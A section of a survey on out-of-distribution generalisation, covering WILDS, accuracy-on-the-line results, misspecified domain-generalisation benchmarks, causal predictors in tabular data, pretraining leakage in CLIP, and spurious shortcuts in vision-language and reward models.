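WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2021, moved the comparison towards such problems. It includes the tumour images from five hospitals and the satellite and camera-trap photographs described in the previous section. Its environments differ by hospital, region, year or camera, as they do in practice, rather than by drawing style. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), large drops in accuracy persisted on these natural shifts even for methods that do well on synthetic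 tasks. Koh and colleagues ran IRM, CORAL and group DRO on WILDS and found no consistent improvement over ordinary training. Galstyan and colleagues similarly found that, on the tumour images, pretrained features lowered the error a great deal and adding IRM made almost no difference.

Averaging results over very different datasets can make methods look tied even if one of them helps on the problem it was designed for. *OoD Bench* (2022) measured two kinds of shift. In diversity shift, the test data contain feature values that are absent from training, such as a new drawing style. In correlation shift, the features are familiar but their correlation with the label changes, as colour does in the coloured digits. The paper then compared methods on two groups of benchmarks, each dominated by one kind of shift, and found that methods with strengths on one group had limitations on the other.

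NICO++, a later benchmark of 200,000 images, introduced numerical measures of how much the inputs and their relation to the labels shift. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026), these measures showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. The paper also applies the DomainBed approach to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It compares nine methods on six datasets, using the same networks, data splits and selection rules, and tests them with corrupted or missing inputs.

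Where the spurious correlation is strong, some methods do beat ordinary training by a wide margin. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains of 38.9 percentage points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on the coloured digits. However, its method receives a small number of unlabelled images from the test environment, so it solves an easier problem than IRM does. Most of the competing methods in the paper also received such images, and some of these still did worse than ordinary training. The paper's explanation is that methods that match the distribution of inputs across environments can align backgrounds or colours instead of the relevant features, and that methods that train on their own guessed labels reinforce their mistakes.

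Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, whose work on batch size appeared earlier, also report a success for invariance without test data. They modified the IRM game so that the environments must agree on a single classifier, and state that this version beat all seven earlier variants of IRM in nearly all settings on seven datasets. Three of the datasets, the coloured digits, PACS and VLCS, are also in DomainBed. The method is their own, and beating other variants of IRM is easier than beating well-tuned ordinary training.

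### Accuracy on the line

The effect of network size in DomainBed suggested that whatever improves a model on data from the training distribution also improves it on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Accuracy on the Line* by measuring the accuracy of many models on both kinds of data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points lay close to a line for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose, and the WILDS satellite and camera-trap images. A model's accuracy on the training distribution therefore predicted its accuracy on shifted data quite precisely, across network designs, training settings, dataset sizes and lengths of training.

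A simple Gaussian model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose that the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the input is $y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then has the accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu}{\sigma \|w\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below $t$. If the noise at test is twice as large, the number in brackets halves for every classifier. A model with 97.7% accuracy on familiar data drops to 84.1%, and one with 99.9% drops to 93.3%. On axes that show the number in brackets instead of the accuracy, all classifiers lie on one line with slope one half. If the noise grows in some directions but not others, the loss depends on which directions a classifier uses, and the points scatter. Miller and colleagues propose a Gaussian theory of this sort,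 in which changes in the covariance of the data affect how strong the correlation is.

All models on the line lose accuracy under the shift, but the best model on familiar data is still the best one on shifted data. A new training method for invariance is therefore useful only if it lifts a model above the line. Otherwise, the same effort would be better put into making an ordinary model more accurate. One could also conclude that spurious features are rare in practice, since a model that relied on them should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it elsewhere.

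The linear relation does not always hold, however. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for the WILDS tumour images and for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that the relation can even turn negative. Noisy labels and many nuisance features, meaning inputs that are irrelevant to the label, are enough to cause this. A plausible explanation is that a model fits the wrong labels by putting small weights on many nuisance features. On familiar data those features vary too little to matter much, but a shift in them can add up to a large change in the model's output. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error under shift and give the conditions on the noise and the nuisance features that make it large. They add that spurious features can create the same conditions, because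 a network that learns a simple shortcut neglects the more complex signal and leaves more of the input to act as nuisance.

### Whether the benchmarks can detect spurious features

Ordinary training is the best method on most benchmarks, which is odd given how much harm spurious features do in theory. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this result reflects a flaw in the benchmarks. A test can detect a model's reliance on a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the label changes enough for that reliance to hurt performance. They derive conditions for this and show that accuracy on the line should disappear when the conditions hold. A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line is therefore unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious features, however large its drop in accuracy.

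We can use the Gaussian model from the earlier discussion of interpolating classifiers to see how large the change has to be. The input is $y\mu_c + \theta y\mu_s$ plus noise of variance 1, where the invariant direction $\mu_c$ has length 1 and the spurious direction $\mu_s$ has length 2. In training, $\theta = 1$. The table compares a classifier that uses only the invariant direction with the most accurate classifier for the training data, which uses both.

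| Value of $\theta$ | Invariant direction only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 84% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 91% |
| 0.31 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 84% | 67% |
| −1 | 84% | 9% |

If the test environment has $\theta = 0.5$, the spurious correlation is half as strong and the second classifier loses eight points. It is still the better of the two in both environments, so the two models lie on a rising line and the comparison favours ordinary training. The order reverses only when $\theta$ is below about 0.31. The second row does not show that the second classifier would be nearly always wrong at $\theta = -1$. An earlier abstract on the same question, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, similarly states that the non-causal correlations must reverse or their signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

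Salaudeen and colleagues then examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most of the leading ones showed accuracy on the line, which makes them misspecified by this argument. The later version of the paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, also lists the few datasets that pass and suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break existing correlations. According to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the team applied the same check to Civil Comments, a dataset of two million public comments on news sites, and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text too.

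In a 2019 study described by Stanford HAI, many chest X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube as treatment after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on tubes does well on such a dataset but misses the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Testing at another hospital would not reveal this if doctors there also took most of their images after treatment. A suitable test set would contain many images of collapsed lungs without tubes and of healthy lungs with them.

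The argument implies that a tie on a misspecified benchmark doesn't show how much the methods rely on spurious features, but not that IRM or its relatives would win on a better benchmark. A benchmark without a line is not necessarily suitable either, since label noise and nuisance features can also destroy the line. A misspecified benchmark is still useful. If future satellite images shift in the same way as those in WILDS, ordinary training is the right choice for them, whichever features it relies on.

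A single benchmark may also contain both examples on which models that are more accurate on familiar data do better after a shift, and examples on which they do not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method for finding the second kind, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models, measured their accuracy on familiar data, and looked for shifted examples that the most accurate models tended to get wrong. They separated out examples that are hard to classify, to avoid mistaking difficulty for a spurious correlation.

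Researchers have found subsets of widely used benchmarks on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to have lower accuracy on shifted data. Some of these subsets contain more than half of the test set. Accuracy on the whole shifted test set can still rise with accuracy on familiar data. Suppose such a subset contains 55% of the test examples, and one model is 60% accurate on both the subset and the rest. If a model that does better on familiar data is 55% accurate on the subset and 90% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is about 71%.

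OODSelect searches for examples that break the pattern, so it could find some by chance. Chance is less likely to be the whole explanation because the subsets are large and their images share recognisable content. A negative relation still does not identify the feature responsible. In a hospital, the subset could coincide with a group of patients, and the model with the best overall score would then be a poor choice for them.

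### Causal features in tabular data

It is hard to tell which features of an image a network uses, and harder to tell which of them are causes. Tables of named variables avoid both problems. Nastl and Hardt used such tables in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), with prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the variables that causally influence the outcome, trained models on either those variables or all of them, and tested the models in a different environment.

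Models given all the variables were more accurate in every task than models given only the causal variables, both in the training environment and in the new one. They also lost no more accuracy when moved to the new environment. Methods designed to exploit causal structure did no better than standard models given the causal variables, and the result held when Nastl and Hardt reclassified variables whose causal role was uncertain.

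These results are direct evidence against a common reading of the theory, that discarding non-causal variables is a good way to prepare a model for ordinary changes of place or time. They do not contradict the theorems, which concern the worst case over environments that can change the non-causal variables without limit, whereas two real populations may differ only mildly. The results have the same pattern as the second row of the Gaussian table, where the classifier that uses both directions is better before and after the shift. The argument of Salaudeen and colleagues implies that such data cannot show what would happen if a correlation reversed.

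Real tabular datasets also fail to meet the theorems' other assumptions. A dataset rarely records every cause of an outcome such as employment, and if the missing causes differ between environments, even the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome can change. Non-causal variables may then be useful substitutes for the missing causes. The equation for the outcome may also differ between places, for instance because their laws differ, and the theorems' guarantee for the causal predictor then does not apply.

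This finding does not necessarily conflict with the Californian and Texan census results from an earlier section, where the densest models did worst in Texas. Aaronson and colleagues did not select columns by their causal role, and their best models for Texas still used about 100 columns or more. Both studies are compatible with keeping many useful variables and removing those likely to behave differently elsewhere.

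### Pretraining and the meaning of a new environment

All these benchmarks treat an environment as new if it is absent from the labelled training data. Most of the networks were pretrained on other data, however, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed for not accounting for this. The usual definition of the task requires that the learner have no information about the test environment, but it doesn't mention pretrained weights, which can leak that information.

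DomainBed's results for each environment are consistent with the concern that pretraining exposes a network to the test environment. On PACS, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 97.2% when photographs were the test environment, compared with 84.7% for art, 80.8% for cartoons and 79.3% for sketches. The network had not trained on the PACS photographs, but it had been pretrained on photographs from ImageNet. Office-Home has the same pattern, with 76.6% on photographs and 75.8% on product pictures, but 61.3% on art and 52.4% on clip art. Photographs may simply be easier to classify, so these figures do not prove that pretraining raised the scores, but they do show that pretraining may already have covered an environment that was left out of training.

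Out-of-distribution generalisation is harder to establish for models trained on data from the web. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images and did unusually well on sketches, paintings and other images that networks trained on ImageNet often misclassify. It may have learned to recognise objects regardless of style, or the test images may have resembled its training images, since the web contains many sketches and paintings.

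In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP generalises well mainly because its training data contains close matches to the test images. They started with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed the images closest to those in the test sets until the rest were no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's images are. They trained CLIP models on the remaining images. Accuracy dropped on some test sets but stayed high overall, so close matches could not be the main explanation.

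The pruned collection still contained many images in the same styles as the test sets, and a model can benefit from training on sketches even if none of them is a near copy of a test sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore separated LAION by style in a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings and paintings. Models trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions than the original results had suggested. A significant part of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new styles came from having trained on those styles.

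The two experiments are consistent if one distinguishes near copies from images that only share a style. Web-scale training helps because it includes many environments that would otherwise be new to the model. This is useful to users, but it does not show how the model would do in an environment that the web does not cover. It also makes benchmarks less informative. If ordinary training and an invariance method tie on sketches after pretraining on sketches, neither has had to generalise to a new style.

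Coverage does not remove spurious correlations either. The web contains images of cows on beaches, but if most cows in the pretraining data stand on grass, cows and grass are still correlated. As the two-bit task showed, training favours a feature that improves prediction on the training distribution, however large the dataset is. However, a model trained on more data may also have better features for the animal itself, in which case the background improves its predictions less. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

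### Vision-language models and reward models

Current models that answer questions about images still learn shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether training on some spurious correlations protects a model against others. It used two open models, Llama-3.2-11B-vision-instruct and Qwen2.5-vl-7b-instruct, and a benchmark of questions that each involve a spurious correlation.

The experiment split the benchmark by type of correlation, with 80% of the types for fine-tuning and 20% for testing, so the models never trained on the test correlations. It varied the share of spurious cases in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, filling the rest with random questions from ordinary benchmarks. As the share of spurious cases rose, both models became more accurate on the unseen correlations. This supports the idea from an earlier section that variety in the training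 data helps.

The same fine-tuning made both models less accurate on questions without a spurious correlation. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* suggests that the models may depend on shortcuts for some of their usual accuracy. The theory predicts this trade-off when a spurious feature carries real information, as colour does in the coloured digits. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut from the fine-tuning data, which is to avoid the obvious answer. That would make them less accurate on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is right. Both models are small and date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't indicate how well the leading models of late 2026 would do. The finding that remains relevant is that robustness to one set of correlations carried over to another, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell.

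Shortcuts also occur in reward models, which predict how much a person would like a response to a given prompt. Developers use the predicted score as the training signal for a language model, so a mistake in the reward model can affect the behaviour of every system trained with it. A multimodal reward model also receives an image as part of the prompt, and its score should depend on whether the response fits that image.

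*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested reward models that saw only the text, with the images removed. These models reached high accuracy on test data from the same source as their training data, because the text alone revealed which response people had preferred, for example through phrasing that differed between good and bad responses in one dataset. Such text-only shortcuts generalised poorly to data from other sources. They also limited the models that had access to the images, which had learned the same shortcuts.

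In the terms used so far, the text pattern is a spurious feature and each preference dataset is an environment. A training algorithm that counteracts the text-only shortcuts raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% across six cases where the training and test data came from different sources. In DomainBed, no method beat ordinary training by more than 1.8 points on average over the seven datasets. The larger gain probably reflects how the comparison was set up as well as the algorithm. The researchers knew in advance which shortcut to look for, whereas IRM was meant for cases where nobody can name the spurious feature. They could also expose the shortcut by removing the images, and the correlation changed between the datasets.
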